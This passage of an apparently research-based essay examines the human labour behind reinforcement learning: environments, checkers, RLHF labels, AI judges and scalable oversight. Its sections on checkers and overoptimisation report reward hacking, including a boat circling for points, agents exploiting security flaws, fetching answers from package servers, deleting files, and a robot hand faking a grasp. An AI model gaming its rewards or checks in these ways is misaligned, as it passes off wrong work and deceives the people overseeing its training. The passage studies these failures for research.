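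In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and didn't finish the race, yet on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

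Anyone who watches the boat can see the problem, but fixing it takes a lot of work. Someone has to watch the agent, understand the task well enough to correct the reward, and train the agent again to find out whether the correction worked. The reward-shaping method that provably leaves the best policy unchanged would avoid some of this work, but OpenAI Five's reward followed that method only loosely, so the guarantee didn't apply.

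### Generating tasks and writing rewards automatically

DeepMind's XLand reduced the work per task by generating tasks with a program. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes three-dimensional worlds with ramps, movable objects and other players. Each player's goal combines simple conditions, such as being near a purple sphere, holding a yellow pyramid or seeing an opponent. People wrote the check for each kind of condition once, and the program could then score any combination. It also selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The last generation of agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

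XLand thus moved the human work from $b$ to $a$. Once the generator existed, each additional task took almost no human work. But the generator could only recombine the parts it had, such as spheres and ramps, so it could not produce tasks that would teach an agent to file a tax return.

Eureka, a method that Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2023, used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 received the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The system trained an agent on each one and measured how well it did the task. GPT-4 then received the best candidate, with numbers showing how the values of its terms had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. After five rounds, its reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks.

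People still had to build the simulator for Eureka and define the measure of success, such as how far a robot ran. That measure is easier to write than a good reward because it doesn't have to guide an untrained agent. Eureka replaced an expert's trial and error with 80 training runs, which suits a developer with many chips and few experts. It helped less with tasks where nobody could write even a crude measure of success.

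Developers have since divided the work in a similar way to create entire tasks for language-model agents. A model writes the task and its checking program, which are kept only if they pass an automatic test.

### How to build a coding environment

An agent that works with software needs a setting to act in, an instruction and a checker, according to Barber and Denain, who drew on information from 18 people at laboratories and companies that build environments. The setting holds the files and tools, and often comes as a container, a package of software that runs the same way on different machines. The checker may be a test program or a language model with a scoring guide. Most mathematics problems, such as those used for DeepSeek-R1, need no setting, which makes them relatively cheap to produce.

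Public software projects are a convenient source of coding tasks because programmers have already reported bugs, repaired them and written tests for the repairs. Suppose a calendar program puts events on 29 February in the wrong week. To make an environment from this bug, a developer restores the program to its state before the repair, installs the software it depended on, and gives the agent the original bug report. At first, three tests fail and 200 pass. The agent succeeds if it gets the three to pass and the 200 still pass.

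*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an automated version of this process. DeepSeek collected millions of bug reports with their repairs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used rules and language models to discard the poor ones. An agent then installed the software and ran the tests. DeepSeek kept an environment only if the human repair fixed at least one failing test and broke none. Tens of thousands of environments met this condition.

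All the parts of a task have to be consistent. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) divides a task into an instruction, its data, a reference solution, the tests and the software it runs in. If someone edits the calendar task to ask for weeks that start on Sunday, but the tests still expect Monday, an agent that follows the instruction will fail.

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek assigns more of this work to agents. One agent checks whether a project can run in a container, picks a starting point and plans the tests. Another sets up the container, writes the task description and removes anything that would give away the solution. Several more agents then attempt the task. An inspector reads their attempts, looking for errors and opportunities to cheat. A repair agent fixes the faults before the task goes back for another check.

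People still supply the raw material for this process. It comes from popular GitHub projects and from coding sessions that DeepSeek's employees and outside partners contributed. DeepSeek favours sessions in which the task was very complex or the model did badly, so the generated tasks reflect problems people actually had.

### What a task costs

Tasks that people build mostly cost between \$200 and \$2,000 each, according to several of Barber and Denain's interviewees. In rare cases, a particularly complex software task can cost \$20,000. Copies of websites and office programs cost extra, from about \$20,000 for a simple website to around \$300,000 for a good copy of a product like the messaging program Slack. One copy may serve hundreds of tasks, and if the Slack copy serves 300, it adds about \$1,000 to the cost of each. Laboratories have outsourced much of this copying because, as SemiAnalysis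 notes, it involves a lot of routine software engineering and slows them down.

The computation for each task costs a similar amount. Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about \$2,400 on computation per task during training. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that spending that much on a poor task makes little sense, and predicts that laboratories will buy fewer, more expensive tasks. Mechanize would profit if they did, but the basic calculation is sound, because saving \$500 on a task is a bad bargain if the agent learns nothing from \$2,400 of computation.

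Tasks also stop being useful as an agent improves, because it learns only from those it sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent. At 2 per cent, a group of 64 attempts has about a 73 per cent chance of including a success. Once the agent succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, a developer might replace the task with a harder one.

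The bug in the calendar program never gets harder, unlike a Go program's opponent, which improves along with the program. A developer who wants to train a coding agent for much longer therefore needs new tasks, so $K$ rises with $N$.

If Mechanize's estimate held at every scale, \$1 billion of computation would use about 420,000 tasks. At \$1,000 each, the tasks would cost \$420 million. A rich developer could pay that, but it would also have to find enough people to make that many good tasks, or get models to make them.

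### How many environments there are

Models already write many of the tasks. The task types and counts reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* show how much of this work DeepSeek had handed to models by the end of 2025.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Setting | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing material |
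| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing material |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Made by models | Written by models |

Models wrote the instructions for 64 per cent of these 85,267 tasks, but they built the setting for only 5 per cent. The other 95 per cent used real search engines, programming tools and software projects.

For the general tasks, an agent collected data from the internet and wrote tools for using it. It then proposed an easy task with a solution and a checking program, revised them until the solution passed the check, and made the task harder. In one example, the user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction, and the price of the second night's hotel determines how much they can spend on meals and tickets. A plan that meets every condition is hard to find but easy to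 check. DeepSeek had its own model try each task 100 times and discarded the tasks the model never solved, which left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks.

Other projects have produced larger collections. In *SynthTools* (2025), language models created and simulated 6,800 environments with 79,925 checkable tasks. *Agent World Model* (2026) presents 1,000 environments for activities such as shopping and travel, each with its own database. *EnvSched* (2026) mentions two much smaller collections, one with 85 environments and 953 tasks, and another with 191 environments and about 7,000 scenarios.

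Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the highest count, about 800,000 software tasks. The model's developers produced them by planting bugs in working programs and generating matching bug reports. Paying people \$200 to \$2,000 to build each task would have cost \$160 million to \$1.6 billion.

Such counts can overstate variety. Planting another bug in a program that already runs is much easier than setting up a new program. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) builds new coding environments and also gets more tasks from existing ones by changing the request or introducing faults. A hundred bugs in one program probably teach an agent less than one bug in each of a hundred programs, but both count as a hundred tasks.

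Some developers are also extending automatic checks beyond code. In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu describes an environment in which an agent makes presentation slides and a program checks their layout. The program can detect text that runs off the edge of a slide, but it would have much more trouble judging whether the presentation is interesting.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the model's ability to construct its own tasks as far from perfect. DeepSeek is trying to improve it with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for tasks that are difficult and free of serious flaws. People often still choose the starting point for these tasks. For *Micius-Flash* (2026), a model for engineering work, experts reviewed real work scenarios from the semiconductor industry before a program turned them into environments. The developers then used the same program for game development,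 so some of the human work carried over to a second field.

DeepSeek attributes essentially all of V4.1-Flash's post-training gains to more, better and more varied data and environments. It left the training algorithm largely unchanged. If DeepSeek's own assessment is right, environments were more of a bottleneck than algorithms. Human work wasn't necessarily the bottleneck, though, because agents did most of the work of building the environments. Performance also kept rising as DeepSeek used more computation for reinforcement learning.

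### What laboratories buy from people

Laboratories are buying more human work despite automation. They pay experts to produce example solutions, build environments and write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. A lawyer's rubric for a contract review might give two points for noticing a missing clause and one for explaining why it matters. A language model can then apply the rubric to any number of attempts.

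The work can be very specialised. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its Project Mercury. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* mentions job advertisements for lawyers to write realistic merger documents and for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. It claims that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts.

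Mercor, an American company that connects experts with AI developers, is an example of how quickly this market has grown. In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported figures from a Mercor financial document, which 茄子 (2026) relayed in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was \$614 million, 70 per cent more than a year earlier. About 91 per cent came from companies that develop AI models, and Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to the experts.

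In November, Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company had raised \$750 million at a valuation of \$20 billion. He said its network had over five million experts. Investors had valued Mercor at about \$10 billion a year earlier (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at \$20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). At the end of the month, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia and was seeking Chinese model developers as customers.

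Most of the five million experts in Mercor's network must do little or no paid work. Payments to them come to about \$410 million, which is two thirds of \$614 million. At an assumed average of \$100 an hour, this would pay for the equivalent of about 4,100 people working full time for six months, or about 20,000 at \$20 an hour. So Mercor doesn't seem to be running out of people in general, though it could still be short of people with a particular skill.

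Environments are a growing part of the business. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over \$1 billion on environments in the following year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about \$19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026. These figures come from different companies, but they suggest that laboratories spend far less on environments than on computation.

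The interviews suggest that this is because laboratories would like to spend more but can't find enough good environments, rather than because environments are cheap and easy to get. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality kept the company from earning more. Another thought it was hard to manage experts and check their work, but not especially hard to find them. Laboratories also have to make sure that the people they pay for their expertise aren't handing the work to a language model.

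### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark for software agents, and estimated that about 30 per cent of its public tasks were broken. Developers use benchmarks mainly to measure agents, but coding environments for training have the same parts and can fail in the same ways. Public benchmarks get more outside scrutiny than private training sets, so there is little reason to assume that training tasks are better.

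A checker can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. If the tests require a function name that the instruction never mentioned, a correct solution can fail. Developers can remove some of these faulty tasks by discarding any that no attempt solves, as DeepSeek did with its general tasks, but this also removes tasks that are merely too hard.

Accepting incorrect work is more dangerous, especially on hard tasks. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the incorrect ones. If half of an agent's attempts are correct, about 95 per cent of the rewarded attempts are correct too. If only 5 per cent of its attempts are correct, the figure drops to about 51 per cent:

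$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.05\times 0.95}\approx 0.51.$$

Almost half the rewards would then go to wrong solutions. If some of these use the same trick to pass the checker, training will make that trick more common. A checker that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless for the hard ones that a better agent needs.

Agents do find such tricks. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned models that looked up solutions or inspected later versions of a project, where the bug was already fixed. While DeepSeek was training V4.1-Flash, agents exploited recently disclosed security flaws and got answers from servers that distribute software packages. Some deleted essential files and crashed the environment, which DeepSeek now counts as a failed attempt.

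A checker can also work as intended and still miss something that matters. A repair may pass the calendar program's tests but be so badly organised that no programmer would accept it. One researcher told Barber and Denain that good engineering involves trade-offs that unit tests don't measure. Somebody has to add standards of good engineering to the checker or judge the work directly.

Developers can use more computation to run more trial attempts and inspections before training begins, which helps to some extent. But a longer training run also gives the agent more chances to find and exploit a flaw that everyone missed. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to this kind of cheating as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

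### How far training carries over

The XLand results are encouraging about how many environments an agent needs. Its agents could take part in almost every generated test task, including games they had never played. With about 30 minutes of extra training, they also learned some complex new tasks that agents starting from scratch didn't learn at all. But the new games used the same kinds of worlds and objects, so the agents didn't face a change as large as moving from chess to accounting.

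For language models, *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports improvements on tests whose environments and tools hadn't appeared in its reinforcement learning. In a comparison, reinforcement learning on general tasks generated by models raised scores on these tests of general tool use, but training on only coding and web search didn't. Training seems to have carried over to new tools, but not from programming to quite different work. If that is typical, a developer gains more from new kinds of environments than from additional coding tasks.

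DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash with several scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools and files. Its performance on a software test rose as this training continued. The need to train with several suggests that even an agent's programming skills may not carry over perfectly when the scaffold changes.

Training on mathematics seems to improve other abilities less than developers once hoped. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but help less with other abilities. This is one person's opinion, and SPIRAL's finding that practice at poker improved mathematics scores suggests that skills can transfer between different kinds of task. Forethought judges that generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited. If that continues, automating AI research may require environments for most parts of a researcher's job, including judging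 which experiments are worth running.

The cost of covering many kinds of work depends heavily on how well skills carry over. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. If skills carried over well enough that 1,000 tasks per occupation sufficed, 800,000 tasks at \$1,000 each would cost \$800 million, less than Anthropic reportedly considered spending on environments in a year. If each occupation needed 100,000 tasks, the cost would be \$80 billion, about four times OpenAI's projected spending on research computation for 2026.

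## Human judgements as the source of reward

When no program can check whether an explanation is clear or a simulated robot's backflip looks right, developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and use it to train the agent. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

These judgements are part of $c$, the human work for each unit of experience, and the estimate of 20 million person-years for OmegaStar assumed that $c$ stays constant as training grows. Developers have never needed anything like that much labelling, but they do need enough labels to keep the reward model accurate, and labellers who can tell good attempts from bad ones.

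### How comparisons become a reward

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The agent acted in its environment and trained on the rewards that the reward model predicted. A program showed a person pairs of short clips of the agent's recent behaviour, and the person picked the better clip, called a tie or said they couldn't tell. The reward model trained on these answers, and the agent continued training on the updated model's predictions.

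The reward model gives each step a number, and the numbers for a clip add up to a total $R$. The Bradley–Terry formula, which T-REX also used, gives the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}.$$

If clip A has a total of 2.0 and clip B has 0.5, the formula gives A an 82 per cent chance of being preferred. As in pre-training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.20 and the reward model hardly changes. If the person picks B, the penalty is 1.70, and training raises B's total and lowers A's. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters answer at random a tenth of the time, which limits the influence of a single careless click.

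Once trained on human comparisons, the reward model can score clips that no person has seen. For each Atari game, contractors made about 5,500 comparisons while the agent trained for 50 million steps. Each comparison showed two 25-step clips, so people saw at most 275,000 steps, or about half a per cent of the total.

That share would have fallen further in a longer run, because the researchers asked for labels less and less often. After $T$ steps, the rate of labelling was roughly proportional to

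$$\frac{5\text{ million}}{T+5\text{ million}},$$

which makes the total number of labels grow with the logarithm of $T$. On this schedule, an agent that trains ten times as long needs less than twice as many labels. The researchers chose the schedule themselves and didn't test such a long run, so this isn't evidence that twice as many would be enough. But it does show how $c$ can fall as training continues.

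The need for new human labels can't fall to zero straight away, because the agent keeps changing. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely. Its reward model had learned only part of what mattered, and further training took the agent into situations that the early labels didn't cover.

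### How many labels developers have used

Early experiments used few human labels and cost little. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. They estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about \$36 at the American minimum wage, already more than the computation, which cost about \$25.

Language models needed more human judgements because they have to respond to a much wider range of requests. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of roughly 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses produces six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine produces 36, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These were less informative than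 the same number of separate judgements, because comparisons from one ranking overlap heavily. OpenAI then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023), in weekly batches so that the reward model kept up with the changing agent. It had stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and moved the effort to comparisons after finding that the model's own answers were often as good as those annotators wrote.

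If each Llama 2 comparison took five minutes, including writing the prompt, collecting them all took about 118,000 hours, or 59 person-years. At \$20 an hour, that labor would cost \$2.4 million. Meta's reward models were still becoming more accurate after a million comparisons.

| System | Human judgements | Training without new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Atari agents, 2017 | About 5,500 comparisons per game | Nearly all of 50 million steps |
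| InstructGPT, 2022 | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | Responses to 31,000 further prompts |
| Llama 2, 2023 | About 1.4 million comparisons | Five successive rounds, with new labels between them |

People also make such judgements without being asked to train a model. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect data, notes that Anthropic's 2022 reward models were first trained on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, with the communities' votes as the preference signal.

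Recent figures are harder to interpret because the labels often come from models. According to the revised DeepSeek-R1 paper, DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs, but the company's DeepSeek-V3 model chose the better response in each pair. The Tulu 3 project used GPT-4o to judge responses. The leading American laboratories rarely publish label counts for their current models. Their growing payments to experts, described in the previous section, suggest that they still want human judgement, though they may now buy it more as rubrics and environments than as comparisons.

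### Training too hard against a reward model

A reward model only approximates what people want, and reinforcement learning will exploit its mistakes. If longer answers were usually better in the labelled examples, the reward model may score longer answers higher in general. The agent at first improves by being more thorough, but later its score keeps rising as it adds unhelpful words.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Using people would have required a huge number of judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its preferences as the truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest. They then trained language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

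In every case, the gold score rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller reward model kept going up. The researchers measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence used earlier to measure departures from human play. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ describes how fast the agent gains at first and $\beta$ how badly the reward model's errors hurt later. The true score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$.

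They found a similar curve for a simpler method called best-of-$n$, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here the true score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. As an invented example, let $\alpha$ be 0.8 and $\beta$ be 0.2. The best true score is then 0.8, at $d=2$, which corresponds to picking from about 150 answers. Picking from about 22,000 answers takes roughly 150 times as much computation, but it raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the true score to 0.6.

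If better labels lowered $\beta$ to 0.15, the peak would move to about 3,300 answers and the true score there would rise to 1.07. More computation would then be useful again, but only because the reward model had improved.

Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ curve on data up to $n=1{,}000$, then checked its prediction at $n=60{,}000$, which is stronger support than a good fit to existing data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, so leaving out a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization.

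Reward exploitation also limits real training runs. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage, because it found that longer training on them could lead the model to exploit the reward. It could train for much longer on mathematics and code, where a program checked the answers.

### How much more labels help

The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing. Above that number, more comparisons led to better true scores and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but repeating the same labels four times in training made no difference.

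Larger reward models also did better with the same labels, so computation can replace some human labelling. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. If that held more widely, an agent wouldn't need more labels merely because it was bigger. The researchers tried only two sizes, though, and warned that their curves might not hold for a model capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

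Their paper didn't find a clean formula for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on how far the policy may move from its starting point, measured as KL divergence, they find that the best possible improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\,K\}}.$$

They model an answer's true quality as a random draw from a bell curve, and training as picking the best answer one can identify. The best of $m$ draws improves only as the square root of the logarithm of $m$, since each further gain requires a much rarer answer. In this model, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about any others, so the gain from training on them can't exceed that of the best of those answers.

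If the number of comparisons $M$ is fixed, raising $K$ beyond about $\ln M$ achieves nothing, even for an agent with plentiful computation. Human input therefore sets a hard ceiling, and more labels raise it very slowly. If the improvement is proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million increases the improvement by only about 24 per cent.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, which a 70-billion-parameter reward model had labelled. They then used each one to select from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest model, the predicted curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best true score. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0 per cent, so the square root is less certain than the finding that returns diminish steeply. The pattern persisted when random noise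 reversed about a third of the labels.

This is good evidence about picking from a fixed model's answers. It is weaker evidence about an agent that learns new skills during training, and the experiments involved no reinforcement learning and no human raters. The theory also assumes that somebody chooses all the pairs for comparison in advance, but a developer can do better by using earlier labels to choose later pairs.

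### Getting more from each label

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compares several ways of using the same number of labels. The standard method, offline RLHF, collects all the comparisons on the original model's responses, fits a reward model to them, then trains the policy against it. The paper's online version updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, so each new label is about the current policy's responses.

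Their best method also chooses which responses a rater compares. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model then predict which response a rater would prefer in each possible pair, and the program sends the rater the pair on which these networks disagree most. For example, when a prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, comparing "positive" with "Neutral." teaches the reward model which answer is right, while comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would teach it almost nothing.

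During online training, performance tended to collapse after some number of batches. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reward signal.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the best method matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000, a measured tenfold gain. The projected thousandfold gain, in which a million comparisons would match a billion, depends on extending two fitted curves far beyond the 200,000 comparisons used in the experiments.

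All the comparisons came from a simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It made random errors, but it had a single, stable set of preferences, unlike a group of people. The pairs that are hardest for the networks may also be hardest for people, so each human answer might take longer and be less reliable. Christiano and colleagues tried a simpler form of the same idea in 2017 and found that it worsened performance on some tasks. Still, a method that needs a tenth of the labels in simulation could be a large improvement even if it needed several times that many with people.

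Pre-training can also reduce the number of labels an agent needs. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, trained an agent for the console game *Bleeding Edge* on 9,875 hours of recorded human play, then on 300 examples of players reaching one of three jump pads. To make the agent prefer a particular pad, they trained a reward model that used the agent's internal representation of the game. The reward model reached over 90 per cent accuracy with about 100 comparisons, which they estimate would take a person less than an hour, and then scored 9,600 episodes by itself.

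The reward models without that representation did worse at every number of comparisons. The agent had already learned from demonstrations how to represent the game, so it needed the labels only to learn which pad was right. The comparisons were again synthetic, and recognising the right pad is a very easy judgement. But the experiment is a small example of one kind of human input reducing the need for another.

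### Replacing the rater with a model

Developers can also get the comparisons from a language model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. The model first used these principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, then trained on the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of responses according to a principle, and the researchers trained the reward model on the results. The model supplied about 183,000 comparisons of harmlessness, while people still supplied about 135,000 of helpfulness.

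Writing the principles takes a fixed amount of human work, since the same 16 sentences can be used to produce any number of labels. In the formula, this moves much of the human work from $c$ to $a$.

The most direct comparison of AI and human labels comes from *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which tested both on summarising Reddit posts. People preferred the model trained on AI labels to one trained only by imitation 71 per cent of the time, and the model trained on human labels 73 per cent of the time. When people compared the first and last of these models with each other, they preferred each equally often. The AI labels agreed with the human ones 78 per cent of the time and cost about 6 cents each, compared with an estimated 67 cents for a human label.

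Whether 78 per cent is good depends on how often people agree with each other. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that, leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81 per cent.

But Meta found much lower agreement on its own test sets for Llama 2, where GPT-4 matched the human choice in 58.6 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 58.1 per cent for safety. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Meta's specially trained reward models matched it in 63.2 and 64.5 per cent. Many of the pairs were nearly equal in quality. The safety reward model agreed with annotators 94 per cent of the time when they called one response significantly better for safety, but only 55 per cent of the time when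 they called the difference negligible or weren't sure. An agreement rate therefore depends as much on the difficulty of the pairs as on the quality of the judge.

AI judges also make systematic mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65 per cent of the time when they swapped the order of the two answers. Some judges rated longer answers too highly, and there were signs that models favoured their own writing. These are old models, and developers now correct for some of the biases. DeepSeek asked for each verdict four times with the order randomised, kept only pairs with a clear difference, and matched the lengths of the better and worse answers.

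A bias in an AI judge that barely affects a benchmark can matter a great deal in training, because training rewards the agent for exploiting it. More AI labels make the reward model a better copy of the judge, including its errors, so they don't solve this problem. In the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, the large reward model was correct by definition, whereas a developer who uses an AI judge still has to find out how far its preferences differ from people's.

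### Rubrics

A rubric leaves less to the judge's discretion than a general instruction to pick the better answer. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a test of medical advice, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria, to which 262 doctors contributed. A language model checks which criteria each answer meets. Producing about ten criteria per conversation takes a lot of specialist work.

Rubrics of this sort also serve as rewards. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on medicine and science questions and found that rubrics worked better than asking a judge for one overall grade. They had a language model write the rubrics, using expert answers as a guide. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also trained with a model as the judge for general tasks, with a separate rubric for each prompt.

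Rubrics make judgement more like a checker, because they require human work for each task rather than each attempt. Like checkers, they also miss whatever nobody listed. If a rubric for medical advice gives points for mentioning each of eight warning signs, an agent may learn to recite all eight to a patient with a mild cold. Someone has to read the answers from time to time to notice such problems and change the rubric.

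| Method | What people supply | When more human work is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by people | A choice between two attempts | When the agent's behaviour changes |
| AI judge with principles | General principles and checks on the judge's verdicts | When the judge turns out to be biased or exploitable |
| AI judge with rubrics | Criteria or expert answers for each task, and audits | For new tasks, and when agents find gaps in the criteria |

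### When few people can judge

Developers can run short of labels, or of people able to give correct ones. More money and better algorithms help much more with the first problem.

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. This is the rate expected if each labeller independently picks the better response 84 per cent of the time, in which case a majority vote of three would be right 93 per cent of the time. Their disagreements add noise, which a developer can reduce by paying for more labels.

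Suppose an agent writes a program with a subtle security flaw that none of the labellers would notice. A thousand of them could vote unanimously for the flawed program. Their agreement rate would be high, but a reward model trained on their votes would learn to ignore such flaws. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which the raters judged a video correctly as far as they could see, but the robot hand in it had learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball.

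The cost also rises with the length of the task. Suppose that an agent does work that would take a person two days and that an expert needs two hours to check one attempt. A comparison then takes four hours. At \$100 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, the label counts from earlier projects would cost:

| Comparisons | Similar to | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,500 | One Atari game | 11 | \$2.2 million |
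| 20,000 | The efficient method of Asghari and colleagues | 40 | \$8 million |
| 200,000 | The offline method it matched | 400 | \$80 million |
| 1,418,091 | Llama 2 | About 2,800 | \$567 million |

A large developer could pay any of these bills, though a tenfold saving in labels is now worth \$72 million. Finding enough people who can judge the work could be harder. If only 50 people in the world could do it, 20,000 comparisons would take all of them about ten months, working full time, and the number of comparisons used for Llama 2 would take them 57 years. The agent would change long before they finished, so many of the labels would describe behaviour it no longer showed.

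Training on two-day tasks requires a reward model, because an expert would take 128 hours to score a single training step with 64 attempts at one task. But the reward model has to learn to recognise good work on these tasks from far fewer examples than developers have had for chat responses, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many it needs.

### Helping people judge

Leike's 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* described several experiments from his time at OpenAI on supervising models whose work people can't easily check. The hope is that an AI assistant can make judging their work easier. An expert might need two hours to find an error in a long program but only ten minutes to confirm one that an assistant has pointed out.

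In one experiment, researchers trained a model to find bugs. People inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded them, which gave the model examples with known answers. The trained critic missed fewer inserted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did. A harder task was helping people tell working programs from broken ones without running the code. People did better on average with the critic, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

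In another experiment, researchers trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. They trained one model to solve school mathematics problems correctly, another to write convincing wrong solutions, and a small model to tell the two apart. As this training continued, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution became more accurate and faster. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at judging its solutions.

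That second result is worrying for anyone hoping to rely on verifiable rewards, because training on correct answers can improve an agent while making its work harder for people to check. People then have to put more effort into judging everything the checker misses. The training for checkable solutions avoided this, but those models fell well short of what Leike thought they could do. He suggested letting a model think freely first and then write a clear solution, which his team had not tried.

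In debate, a related method, two models argue for different answers and a person decides. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read and quote. People chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. This is a large gain, but few quotations from a two-day engineering project could settle a question as a quotation from a story can.

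Leike also considered whether a strong model could learn the right standard from a weaker judge. His team trained large models on labels from small ones, which stood in for people supervising a more capable model. The large models clearly outperformed their supervisors on many language tasks, but hardly improved on them at predicting human preferences. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF won't scale to models that are better than their raters, though he noted that people make different mistakes from small models.

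All these experiments used models that are now at least two years old, on tasks that take minutes. Today's critics should be much better at finding errors, but today's agents can also produce work whose errors are much harder to find. Asghari and colleagues propose, but have not tested, combining their way of choosing questions with AI assistance. A person would then check a model's argument for preferring one response instead of comparing two long responses unaided.

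## The forecasting argument, premise by premise

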